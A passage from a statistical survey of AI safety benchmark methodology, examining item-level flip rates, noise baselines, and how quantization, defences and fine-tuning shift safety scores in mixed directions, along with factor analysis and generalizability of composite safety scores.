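Both groups show a significant effect, but the effects almost cancel when combined. This does not establish that the repeated details cause sycophancy. The groups depend on what each model wrote under map-reduce, so their questions may differ in other ways. The groups also contain different mixes of models: 50.4% of Opus's answers fall into the second group, compared with 25.8% of Llama 4's. The p-values treat different models' answers to the same question as independent.

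### The repeat-run baseline

Some items flip even when nothing about the system changes, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an item has probability p of a safe response, two runs under the same condition disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). A benchmark made up of items with p = 0.9 would therefore have a flip rate of 18%, and one made up of items with p = 0.5 would have a flip rate of 50%. In both cases, about half the flips would go in each direction.

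Setting the *temperature*, which controls how random the output is, to zero removes most of this variation. Gringras did this for every model that allows it, but GPT-5.2 does not. Even at temperature zero, how a server batches requests can change some answers. The 30.9% flip rate comes from comparing map-reduce with direct prompting. To find out how much of it map-reduce caused, an evaluator would also need the flip rate between two runs of direct prompting.

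A second run of the new condition is also useful. Suppose an item's probability of a safe response rises from 0.5 to 1. Two baseline runs disagree on it half the time, and so do a baseline run and a run under the new condition. The flip rate between conditions is therefore no higher than the rate between baseline runs, even though the item has improved by 50 percentage points.

With two runs of each condition, an evaluator can separate the effect from the noise. Let F₀₁ be the flip rate between the conditions, and let F₀₀ and F₁₁ be the flip rates between repeat runs of the baseline and of the new condition. For an item with probabilities p₀ and p₁, the expected values are

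F₀₁ = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)

F₀₀ = 2p₀(1 − p₀)

F₁₁ = 2p₁(1 − p₁)

and if the runs are independent, it follows that

F₀₁ − (F₀₀ + F₁₁)/2 = (p₁ − p₀)²

The left-hand side, averaged over all items, estimates the mean squared change in the probability of a safe response. Squares can't be negative, so gains and losses do not cancel.

Suppose two direct runs of the factual-recall control disagreed on 20% of answers and two map-reduce runs disagreed on 24%, an average of 22%. The mean squared change would be 0.309 − 0.22 = 0.089. Its square root is about 0.30, so a typical item's chance of a correct answer would have changed by about 30 pp. If both pairs of runs had disagreed on 30.9% of answers instead, the estimate would be zero, and map-reduce would have caused none of the flips.

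### Item-level changes under irrelevant text

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models on four question-answering benchmarks to measure item-level changes. They placed about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, spread over ten different texts.

Zhang and colleagues measured *instability*, the average size of the change in accuracy on a question, in either direction. Like the flip rate, instability includes random differences between runs. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the accuracy of two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 pp on average even if the added text has no effect (our calculation). They therefore simulated experiments with no effect by resampling the answers given without the text, and subtracted the average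 instability in those simulations from the measured instability.

After this correction, GPT-4.1 had an instability of 4.3 pp on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, although its overall accuracy did not change. Its accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 pp on the tenth of questions with the largest losses. Across all 32 model-benchmark pairs, the median change in overall accuracy was about 0.7 pp in either direction, while the median instability was about 4 pp (our calculation from the published results).

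The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes on the same questions was 0.00, so a list of questions that became harder for one model would not help predict another model's failures. Performance tended to change more on questions where a model was already uncertain, but that uncertainty did not predict whether performance would improve or worsen.

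These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and the added text was deliberately meaningless. The results show that item-level cancellation can persist after a correction for noise, but we can't use them to estimate how much of the flipping on safety tasks is noise.

Balanced flips can still matter. If the deployed system receives the same mix of prompts as the benchmark, users see the same number of unsafe responses as before, but the new failures may be more serious than the ones that disappeared, or affect different users. A developer who has added safeguards for known failures may also have none for the new ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that a changed answer at one step of an agent's work can lead to an irreversible action.

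### How far to split the results

Smaller groups give noisier estimates. The 800 BBQ questions cover nine categories, so each category has about 44 disambiguated questions. With a flip rate of 10%, the 95% interval for one model on those 44 questions would extend about 9 pp either side of the estimate. Six models, nine categories and two kinds of question make 108 groups for each scaffold. Even if the scaffold had no effect, about five groups would show a significant effect at the 5% level (our calculations).

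Opposite signs are also more likely to appear when results are split into more groups. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) measures whether a stored memory helps or harms an AI agent in different cases. None of 35 memories helped in some relevant cases and harmed in others, but this is weak evidence that relevant memories have consistent effects, because most of the memories had few relevant cases. When the researchers drew equally small samples from randomly chosen cases, 63% of the samples also contained no such reversal. An evaluator who compares reversals between two sets of results should likewise use the same number of groups in each set.

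A striking result in one small group often shrinks in a hierarchical model. In a pilot study of how well a language model judges safety responses, Reynolds had 54 responses to only 18 items. With clustering by item, the intervals for four of six kinds of label were too wide to show whether the judge differed from one that always gives the same label. In the hierarchical model, the one striking difference between judges moved most of the way to the group average, and its interval then included zero.

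How finely to split the results should depend more on how they will be used than on how many groups the data allow. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a report must keep the detail that later claims will need, because an average can make different situations look the same. For safety benchmarks, we would always split by model and by the kind of response that counts as safe, such as refusing or answering. Finer categories are worth testing if the evaluator has named them in advance or can recheck them on new items. A single run per condition is too noisy to show which individual items changed, but the mean squared change across items can still show whether there are real changes overall.

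The flip rate also determines how small a group can be before an equivalence test becomes useless. If flips are balanced, the standard error of the net change is √(F/n) for n items. The 90% interval fits within ±2 pp only if

n ≥ F × (1.645/0.02)² ≈ 6,765 × F

Showing equivalence to within 2 pp takes about 680 items at a flip rate of 10%, and about 2,100 at the 30.9% seen on the factual-recall control. With one model's 400 disambiguated BBQ questions, a study could show equivalence only if the flip rate were below about 6%. With the 125 harmful prompts in XSTest/OR-Bench, at most two responses could flip, so a study of this size could almost never show that a scaffold leaves one model's refusals of harmful requests unchanged to within that margin.

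## Task-by-task effects of quantization, defences and fine-tuning

The statistically established reversals described so far all come from one study of scaffolds. Compressing a model, training it to resist a particular risk or fine-tuning it for a new job could also raise some safety scores and lower others. Researchers have published many apparent examples, but few of these studies report enough data to tell real differences between tasks from noise.

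### Quantization

Kadadekar's study of quantization compares 51 checkpoints of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Most are at different levels of GGUF, a file format for running models locally. The others are 4-bit versions made with two other methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Each checkpoint answered 468 safety prompts from AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), a jailbreak test, TruthfulQA and BBQ.

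The paper lists ten checkpoints whose refusal rate fell by more than 10 percentage points while their text quality stayed about the same or improved. The table shows those falls, with a dash for combinations not on the list.

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ | GGUF at 2 or 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 | −68.2 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 | −20.9 | – |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 | −12.3 | −11.4 |
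| Phi-2 | – | −55.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | −12.3 |

Sampling error can't explain the largest falls. All ten are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that the refusal rate was measured on 220 prompts. The standard error of each fall is then at most 4.8 pp, so even the smallest of the ten is about 2.4 standard errors from zero (our calculation). The smaller falls are probably overstated, because the list includes only the worst of 45 quantized checkpoints. The quantization method also matters more than the number of bits. With a language model as judge, the refusal rate changed by up to 56.8 pp under AWQ, but by no more than 2.7 pp under a common 4-bit GGUF level.

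Kadadekar does not report the corresponding changes on TruthfulQA and BBQ, or any standard errors for the task effects. Without them, we can't calculate Cochran's Q or tell whether the other scores moved in the opposite direction to refusal.

The mixed signs in the 36 quality–safety correlations, which Kadadekar likens to Simpson's paradox, don't measure task effects and could easily be due to chance. If the true correlations were all zero, each pairing would still show both signs across six models 31 times out of 32, and all 36 pairings would do so about 32% of the time if they were independent (our calculation). Kadadekar describes the result as a directional screen and relies more on the falls in refusal.

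Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) publish enough data in *Jagged Robustness* for a rough calculation of Q. They compared Qwen3-4B at its usual 16-bit precision with two 4-bit versions (AWQ and INT4) and an 8-bit version (INT8), using 300 prompts per task. Besides BBQ and TruthfulQA, the tasks include SORRY-Bench, which contains harmful requests, and DeceptionBench, which measures how often a model goes along with requests to deceive. Another language model judged the responses to the last two.

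The table gives the task effects in percentage points. We reversed signs where necessary so that a positive effect always means greater safety. We calculated the standard errors, averages and Q from the published rates, treating responses as independent.

| Task | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | +1.7 | +2.0 | −3.0 | 4.0 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.7 | −1.2 | +0.4 | 4.1 |
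| DeceptionBench | −4.3 | −2.7 | −11.0 | 4.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | +1.3 | +3.7 | −4.3 | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| Average, equal weights | −0.5 | +0.5 | −4.5 | 1.9 |
| Q (3 df) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.1 | |

There is little evidence that AWQ's near-zero average comes from opposing effects cancelling out. Its estimates are two gains and two losses, but its Q is far below the 5% threshold of 7.8 (p ≈ 0.55), so four identical effects could easily have produced them. INT4's average loss of 4.5 pp is significant (p ≈ 0.02), but the differences between tasks are not (p ≈ 0.25).

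Agnihotri and colleagues did not test these differences. They describe the free-text results as clear evidence of uneven degradation, and suggest that results degraded more on DeceptionBench than on SORRY-Bench because DeceptionBench's requests are subtler. Under INT4, the effects on the two benchmarks differ by 6.7 pp with a standard error of 5.1 pp (p ≈ 0.19), so the difference may be due to chance. They acknowledge in their limitations that they have no confidence intervals and that close results are hard to distinguish from noise.

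Our standard errors are probably too large, because they ignore the pairing between answers to the same items. If about 12% of BBQ answers flipped under AWQ, the paired standard error on BBQ would be half the one in the table. Halving all four standard errors would raise Q to about 8.4 for AWQ and 17 for INT4, making both significant. The Gail–Simon test for a reversal would still not be significant for AWQ, because the smaller sum would be about 2, below the critical value of 5.4. An analyst with the item-level scores could settle whether the effects differ.

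Q is much larger for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Under INT4, its BBQ score fell by 2.6 pp, its TruthfulQA score rose by 3.0 pp, and the share of SORRY-Bench requests it fulfilled rose by 20.9 pp, from 56.7% to 77.6%. Q for these three tasks is about 39 on 2 degrees of freedom, and nearly all of it comes from the loss of safety on SORRY-Bench.

That loss may be mostly a scoring problem. Agnihotri and colleagues flagged 42% of the INT4 responses on SORRY-Bench as incoherent for repeating the same phrases, up from 3% at full precision. At most 58% of the INT4 responses can therefore be both coherent and harmful, compared with at least 53.6% at full precision, a rise of no more than about 4.4 percentage points (our calculation). A repetitive response could still contain useful instructions, but a Q of 39 is weak evidence that quantization affected willingness to help with harm differently from bias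 or truthfulness.

Other work on quantization also reports effects in mixed directions. *QuantiBias* (2026) finds that refusal and multiple-choice bias scores stay flat while bias in open-ended text rises, so averaging them would dilute the effect rather than cancel it. It also summarises a study by Marcuzzi and colleagues, in which aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping and reduced toxicity across 13 benchmarks. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports an overall decline in both fairness and safety, but quantized models tended to become more biased on ambiguous questions while staying stable or improving slightly on disambiguated ones. The multi-agent scaffold had the opposite pattern across these two question types on BBQ.

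*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites six audits whose reported effects differ in sign across models and methods. The researchers compare the real quantization error with artificial versions, including a mirror image, shuffled copies and scaled copies. If a shuffled error of the same size changes refusal just as much, the sign of the effect on one model is weak evidence about the quantization method. An evaluator could run the same comparison on several benchmarks to check whether a reversal comes from the method or from one arbitrary disturbance of the weights.

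### Defences against a single risk

A defence aims to improve one kind of behaviour, but it may have side effects on other tasks. *From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 defended models with the models they came from. The 12 defence strategies include further training on human preferences, unlearning (removing selected knowledge), direct edits to the weights, and training with added noise to protect private data. Five of the models had defences against harmful output, four against bias and five against privacy leaks.

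They scored each model on three measures for each of these risks. The table shows the relative change, in percent, on the six privacy and bias measures for the five models with defences against harmful output. A positive number means more risk, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Defended model | Privacy judgement | Private requests answered | E-mail addresses leaked | Agreement with stereotypes | Errors in recognising stereotypes | Biased questions answered |
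|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | +5.9* | −83.1* | +3.3* | 0.0 | −31.0* | −2.2* |
| Vicuna | +46.7* | −6.7* | +9.8* | +12.8* | +56.7* | 0.0 |
| Mistral | +100.0* | +6.2* | +51.9* | +35.2* | +100.0* | 0.0 |
| Zephyr | +19.7* | −36.8* | +27.3* | +3.6* | +1.0* | +1.1* |
| Llama 2 | +21.5* | +32.0 | +1.7 | −2.4* | −25.8* | 0.0 |

Three of the models refused more direct requests for private information but leaked more e-mail addresses from their training data. For Beaver-7B, the three privacy changes average about −25%, which looks like a clear improvement even though two of the measures got worse.

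The four defences against bias had more uniform side effects, making 20 of 24 other measures significantly worse and none better. The defence in DAMA-7B, which edits the weights to reduce gender stereotypes, raised compliance with harmful instructions by 72.4% and refusals of harmless requests by 20.0%. A general shift towards answering or refusing can't explain both increases, because it would have raised one measure and lowered the other.

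Across all 14 models and their six non-target measures, we count 53 significant increases in risk, 10 significant decreases and 21 non-significant changes. Five models had significant changes in both directions. Meng and colleagues call these cross-risk effects "interactions", but they tested each measure separately and did not test whether a defence's effects on two measures differ.

The p-values also leave out a major source of uncertainty, the limited set of prompts. Each t-test compares five runs before the defence with five runs after it, so it measures only variation between runs. If a model gives almost the same answers every time, even a tiny change becomes statistically significant. For one privacy defence, a 0.5% relative fall in harmful compliance was significant, while a 21.2% rise in errors at recognising stereotypes was not.

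We can't calculate Q for this study. The tables give relative changes without the original rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 40% to 60%. Four entries are exactly +100.0%, which may mean that larger changes were capped at that value. A proper test would need the rates before and after each defence, along with item-level scores or standard errors that account for the choice of prompts.

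### The neuron-level explanation

Meng and colleagues attribute the side effects to "conflict-entangled" neurons, units inside the model that increase one risk and reduce another. They looked for these neurons in three steps:

1. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to risky outputs, by raising its activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the output's probability. They kept the top 0.05% to 0.15% of neurons for each risk.
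2. They selected neurons that appeared on the lists for two risks with opposite signs. In one Mistral model, 26 neurons linked bias and privacy in this way, out of about 458 on the bias list.
3. They checked whether the defence had changed the activation of these neurons in the direction that would raise or lower each risk, and compared this with the benchmark results.

The directions agreed in most cases, including four of the five defences against harmful output. If agreement were a coin toss, at least four of the five would agree 19% of the time (our calculation). When the prediction from the neurons was unclear, the researchers looked more closely at the most influential neurons and concluded that these mostly agreed too, although this second look makes agreement easier to find.

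Each selected neuron has opposite effects on two risks, so any change in its activation counts as raising one and lowering the other. These neurons could explain why a successful defence makes another risk worse, but not why it sometimes lowers both. Most of the significant side effects were increases in risk, so a rule that always predicted an increase would also agree with most of the results.

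Meng and colleagues tested whether switching off the selected neurons reduces the probability of risky outputs. The result supports the neurons' role in those outputs, but their link to the side effects rests on matching directions, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. A more direct test would restore the original activations of only these neurons in a defended model. If the explanation is right, this should shrink the side effects more than restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons would.

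### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect varies between runs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, repeating each run with five random seeds, and scored the models on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench.

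Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially for both models on both datasets, but the size of the rise varied by seed. The spread was widest among Llama models trained on Dolly for the same number of passes, which complied with 73% to 82% of the requests. Part of this spread came from randomness in sampling the responses at a temperature of 0.7.

Fraser and colleagues used one benchmark, so their study can't show whether fine-tuning affects some safety benchmarks differently from others. It does show a weakness in studies that fine-tune a model once and compare its results on several benchmarks. Even a precisely measured difference between two task effects might apply only to that run. To check, an evaluator would repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds, score each model on all the benchmarks, and see whether the difference recurs.

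The direction of the effect also depended on the model. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, its harmful compliance fell. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after fine-tuning, so this result may not reflect the effect of the training data.

The follow-up by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks: SORRY-Bench, two BeaverTails sets, and the unsafe prompts from XSTest. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of responses that Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labelled harmful. A positive number means the model became less safe. We calculated the changes from the published rates for the version of each model that was most accurate at its new task.

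| Fine-tuned on | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (maths problems) | +1.8 | +1.8 | −18.6 | +0.2 |
| Science10k (science questions with reasoning) | +1.4 | −1.5 | −12.9 | −1.1 |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | +1.3 | +1.4 | +21.7 | +29.0 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false questions) | +7.8 | +2.7 | −21.8 | +0.3 |

The direction of the effect differs between models and between training datasets, but some of the largest changes may be scoring errors. Fine-tuning on ARC trains a model to reply with a single letter, and the fine-tuned models often replied this way to harmful requests too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so the increases of 21.7 and 29.0 pp may have little to do with a tendency to cause harm.

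These figures pool all four benchmarks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report that, after fine-tuning on GSM8k, Llama-8B gave far fewer harmful responses than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 clearly harmful requests. Both benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a general shift towards refusing would have improved both scores.

The paper shows this result in a graph and gives no standard errors or test of the difference. The original Llama-8B gave harmful responses to about 5% of all the prompts. If its rate was also about 5% on each of these two benchmarks, the effects for a single fine-tuned model would have to differ between them by about 4 percentage points to be significant (our calculation, treating responses as independent). To calculate Q, we would need the rates on each benchmark before and after fine-tuning.

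The choice of scorer can also reverse an apparent trend. As training on Alpaca continued, Llama Guard flagged fewer of Llama-1B's responses as harmful, while SORRY-Bench's own classifier flagged more as complying with harmful requests. Both results may be accurate, because Llama Guard measures harmful content and the SORRY-Bench classifier measures whether the response helps with the request.

### How often the signs differ

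Opposing effects are common in these studies, but the evidence that they are real varies. The table covers the studies that give the direction of a single change's effects on several tasks.

| Study | Comparisons | Effects in both directions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras | 3 scaffolds, 4 tasks each | 3 | significant reversal for 2 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | 6 quantized models, 3 or 4 tasks each | 6 | no significant reversal |
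| Meng and colleagues | 14 defended models, 6 non-target measures each | 5 | separate tests over repeated runs |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 3 fine-tuning datasets for Llama-8B, 4 tasks each | at least 1 | graph without standard errors |

All six quantization comparisons from Agnihotri and colleagues include both positive and negative changes, but we would expect about five of the six to do so by chance if quantization had no effect.

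The number of defended models with significant changes in both directions depends on whether the count includes the risk that the defence targets. On the other measures, only 5 of the 14 models had significant changes in both directions, but 13 had at least one significant increase in risk. If every defence also reduced its target risk, as intended, all 13 would have changes in both directions. An average that includes the target risk is therefore much more likely to hide a side effect.

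Publication probably makes reversals look more common than they are, since a surprising loss of safety is more interesting than a small change in the same direction everywhere. If half of published studies reported a reversal, and studies with one were three times as likely to be published, only a quarter of all studies would have found one. Selection also happens within papers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe the GSM8k result as their clearest example, and Kadadekar's list includes only checkpoints that crossed a threshold.

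Selection probably doesn't explain the multi-agent scaffold's reversal, which has a p-value below 10⁻¹² and comes from a study with registered hypotheses. Opposing task effects therefore do occur, but we can't estimate from these studies what share of model changes produce them. To do that, we would need a list of changes and benchmarks fixed in advance, with every task effect and its standard error published whatever the result.

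## Which safety benchmarks can share an average

An average is most informative when its tasks measure related behaviour and score it in the same direction. Evaluators usually check this by asking whether the tasks rank a set of models in a similar order.

### Correlations between benchmarks

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one score. Three of them (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team) contain harmful requests, and the other two are XSTest and BBQ. *SSP-Bench* measures safety as the share of about 1,800 newly generated harmful prompts that a model refuses or answers safely, and compares each score with that measure.

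The comparison uses Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It equals the share of model pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| HELM score | τ with the new safety measure | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.645 | 0.012 |
| HarmBench | 0.644 | 0.009 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.422 | 0.108 |
| BBQ | 0.067 | 0.862 |
| XSTest | −0.511 | 0.047 |
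| HELM's average | 0.600 | 0.017 |

XSTest correlates negatively, probably because strict models refuse more of its harmless prompts. But only ten models, from five developers, had scores on both measures. By our calculation, the correlations for SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench remain significant after a Holm correction for the five benchmarks, but the correlation for XSTest does not.

HELM's average includes one opposing benchmark but still puts 36 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the new measure. In the other leaderboard that *SSP-Bench* examines, two opposing moderation tests out of nine brought the correlation down to about zero. The difference may be due to how widely the scores vary. A benchmark's influence on a ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores, so a test on which models range from 40% to 95% can affect the ranking more than several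 tests on which they all score about 95%.

HELM has several benchmarks of the second kind. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found average pass rates of 92% to 94% on SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 67% on HarmBench. When nearly every model passes nearly every item, a low correlation may only mean that the benchmark no longer separates the models.

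### Latent factors

With many benchmarks, pairwise correlations become hard to interpret. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, instead starts from the individual answers. It assumes that each test-taker has an ability that nobody can observe directly, and estimates it from the items they pass and fail. In a common version, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

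Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination a determines how sharply the probability of passing changes with ability. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time, and a model one unit below it passes 12%. "Ability" only means a tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards.

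In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this method to eight benchmarks and 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying traits, or *factors*, that could produce the correlations between benchmarks. A benchmark's *loading* is the strength and direction of its link to a factor.

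One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table shows the three-factor solution.

| Factor | Benchmark | Intended to test | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | refusal of harmful requests | language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | refusal of harmful requests | fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | refusal of harmful requests | language model |
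| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench (hard) | over-refusal | language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | truthfulness | similarity to reference answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | refusal of harmful requests | classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | refusal of harmful requests | string matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | contextual harm | string matching |

A benchmark's stated purpose does not reliably predict which factor it falls under. Five of the eight benchmarks were meant to test refusal of harmful requests, but they fall under three different factors. Averaging those five because of their labels would mix traits, and refusal strictness was practically uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01).

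The factors match the benchmarks' scoring methods more closely than their stated purposes. All four benchmarks in the first group use language models as judges, and both benchmarks in the third use string matching. Some of the grouping could therefore come from the scorers, although a shared scorer can't explain why OR-Bench moves in the opposite direction from the other three benchmarks in its group. Rescoring all the responses with a single judge would help show how much of the grouping comes from the scorers.

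Some of the criteria Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used indicate two factors and others indicate three, so they treat only "at least two" as robust. They describe the factor names as summaries, since no one has validated the factors as real traits.

### From correlations to an average

The average correlation between benchmarks determines how consistent their average is. For K benchmarks with an average pairwise correlation of r, a standard measure of consistency is

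consistency = Kr ÷ (1 + (K − 1)r)

This is the expected correlation between their average and the average of K other benchmarks of the same kind. We calculated it from the correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report.

| Benchmarks in the average | Average correlation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench, with OR-Bench reversed | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.73 |
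| TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| All eight | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench | −0.18 | below zero |

The first and last rows contain the same three benchmarks, and reversing OR-Bench's scores makes their average highly consistent. But OR-Bench was already scored in the right direction, so the average with OR-Bench reversed measures a model's strictness well but its safety poorly.

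Even a single benchmark score can average several tendencies, and the HarmBench score probably does. Stewart and colleagues fitted several versions of a statistical model to the answers of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items, then tested each version on held-out answers. The best version with one ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258.

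Some safety benchmarks also depend heavily on general capability. Ai2, an AI research institute, found this for WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models that reasoned better had lower WMDP scores, because models score higher when they fail to provide the knowledge. A compression method that made a model less capable could therefore raise the model's WMDP score, and in an average that gain could offset a real loss of safety on another benchmark.

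Item response theory also has weaknesses here. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, but in these studies the test-takers are models, and there are many more items than models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted an item response model to two random halves of their sample, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%.

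The standard model also assumes that success always moves in one direction as the trait increases. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) raises this as a limitation for behavioural tendencies. The assumption suits arithmetic better than caution, because an AI model can be too cautious or not cautious enough.

### Generalizability

*Generalizability theory* asks how far a ranking would hold up with other benchmarks and other test conditions. Its coefficient G runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

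G = σ²ₘ ÷ (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘᵦ/B + σ²ₘₛ/S + σ²ₑ/(BS))

In this formula, σ²ₘ is the variance between models' true averages. σ²ₘᵦ measures how much the differences between models change from one benchmark to another, and σ²ₘₛ measures how much they change from one scaffold to another. σ²ₑ is the remaining variance. B and S are the numbers of benchmarks and scaffold conditions, and increasing either reduces the error.

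For the scaffolding study, Gringras reports G = 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. By our calculation, this estimate implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 pp for the models' true averages and about 4.5 pp for the error in each average.

The interval is too wide to call the composite either reliable or worthless. A G of 0 would mean the average doesn't distinguish the models beyond these particular benchmarks and scaffolds, while a G of 0.879 would be very good. The analysis includes only five models because Gemini 3 Pro lacks sycophancy results. Gringras obtained the interval by resampling those five models 10,000 times, but only 126 different combinations are possible (our calculation). G exceeded 0.70 in 18.4% of the resamples.

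The estimate is also sensitive to the data. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and to 0.37 with a method that can include all six models. The first version of the study reported 0.000, and the revised analysis still gives 0.00 with the data Gringras later excluded. An estimate of exactly zero usually means that the formula gave a negative variance between models and the analyst replaced it with zero, so it doesn't prove that the true value is zero.

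Adding benchmarks would raise G, but slowly. Gringras estimates that G would reach 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Reaching 0.8 would take about 45 benchmarks of the same kind, by our rough calculation from the published figures.

The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in individual scores, compared with 0.5% for the scaffold and 1.5% for the interaction between the two. This isn't an argument against averaging, because it mostly reflects differences in benchmark difficulty, which affect every model and scaffold alike and cancel out when they are compared on the same items. Interactions matter more for averaging, and the one between model and benchmark explains 1.9% of the variance, more than the 1.5% explained by overall differences between models.

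Gringras calculates G for the ranking of models. An evaluator who wants to know whether a scaffold is safe needs to calculate it for the ranking of conditions instead. We did this for direct prompting and the three scaffolds, weighting the twelve task effects equally, and the estimated G is zero. The four conditions' averages differ no more than we would expect from how much their effects vary between benchmarks. With only four conditions, this estimate is as uncertain as the original figure, but it gives no support for using this average to predict how the scaffolds would rank on other benchmarks.

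### Similar rankings, different responses

Two tasks can rank models identically even if a scaffold raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one task and 80%, 70% and 60% on another. A scaffold then adds 5 pp to every score on the first task and subtracts 5 pp from every score on the second. The correlation between the tasks is 1 before and after, but the scaffold's average effect across them is zero. Adding the same amount to every model's score on a task never changes the correlation, so correlations across models give no information about the average effect of a change.

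A simple model explains when the two go together. If a change shifts a trait that several tasks share, the effect on task k is roughly

dₖ = λₖΔ + eₖ

where Δ is the shift in the trait, λₖ is the task's loading and eₖ is an effect specific to that task. Correlations across models give information about λₖ. If a system prompt makes a model stricter and does nothing else, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench should both rise and the OR-Bench score should fall. But the correlations don't reveal eₖ, which may be larger than the shared part.

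Map-reduce probably has effects of this kind. Three of the four tasks in the scaffolding study are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually drops the answer options when it writes its sub-questions. Gringras found option markers in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five inputs at any later position before the final call. Losing the options could have contributed to the large losses on both BBQ and TruthfulQA, even if the two benchmarks measure unrelated traits. But the average sycophancy score hardly changed, and those questions are also multiple-choice, so a shared format does not guarantee that scores change together either.

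An evaluator can look for task-specific effects with a test of *differential item functioning*. In one such test, Stewart and colleagues grouped models with similar estimated refusal ability, then checked whether one developer's models passed a particular item more often than another's. Comparing conditions instead of developers would identify items on which a scaffold changes the score more than the overall shift in ability predicts.

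A more direct check is to correlate task effects across past changes. An evaluator with results for 30 earlier scaffolds, prompts and compression levels can see which tasks tended to rise and fall together. Noise will make these correlations too small:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variance in each task's measured effects that come from real differences between changes. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 pp and each estimate has a standard error of 3 pp, both shares are 0.5, and even two tasks that always respond identically will show a correlation of only about 0.5. The scaffolding study has just three changes, too few for such a check.

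### One score or several

The practical case for a composite is that someone eventually has to weigh all the results to make a single decision to deploy or reject a system. An average makes the weights explicit and applies them consistently. It also has less sampling error: if four tasks each have a standard error of 2 pp, their equally weighted average has a standard error of 1 pp. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, describe the average across many benchmarks as a signal that helps guide the use of models in practice. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can be enough to rank overall safety for some purposes. For example, HELM's average tracks the new safety measure almost as well as HarmBench alone does.

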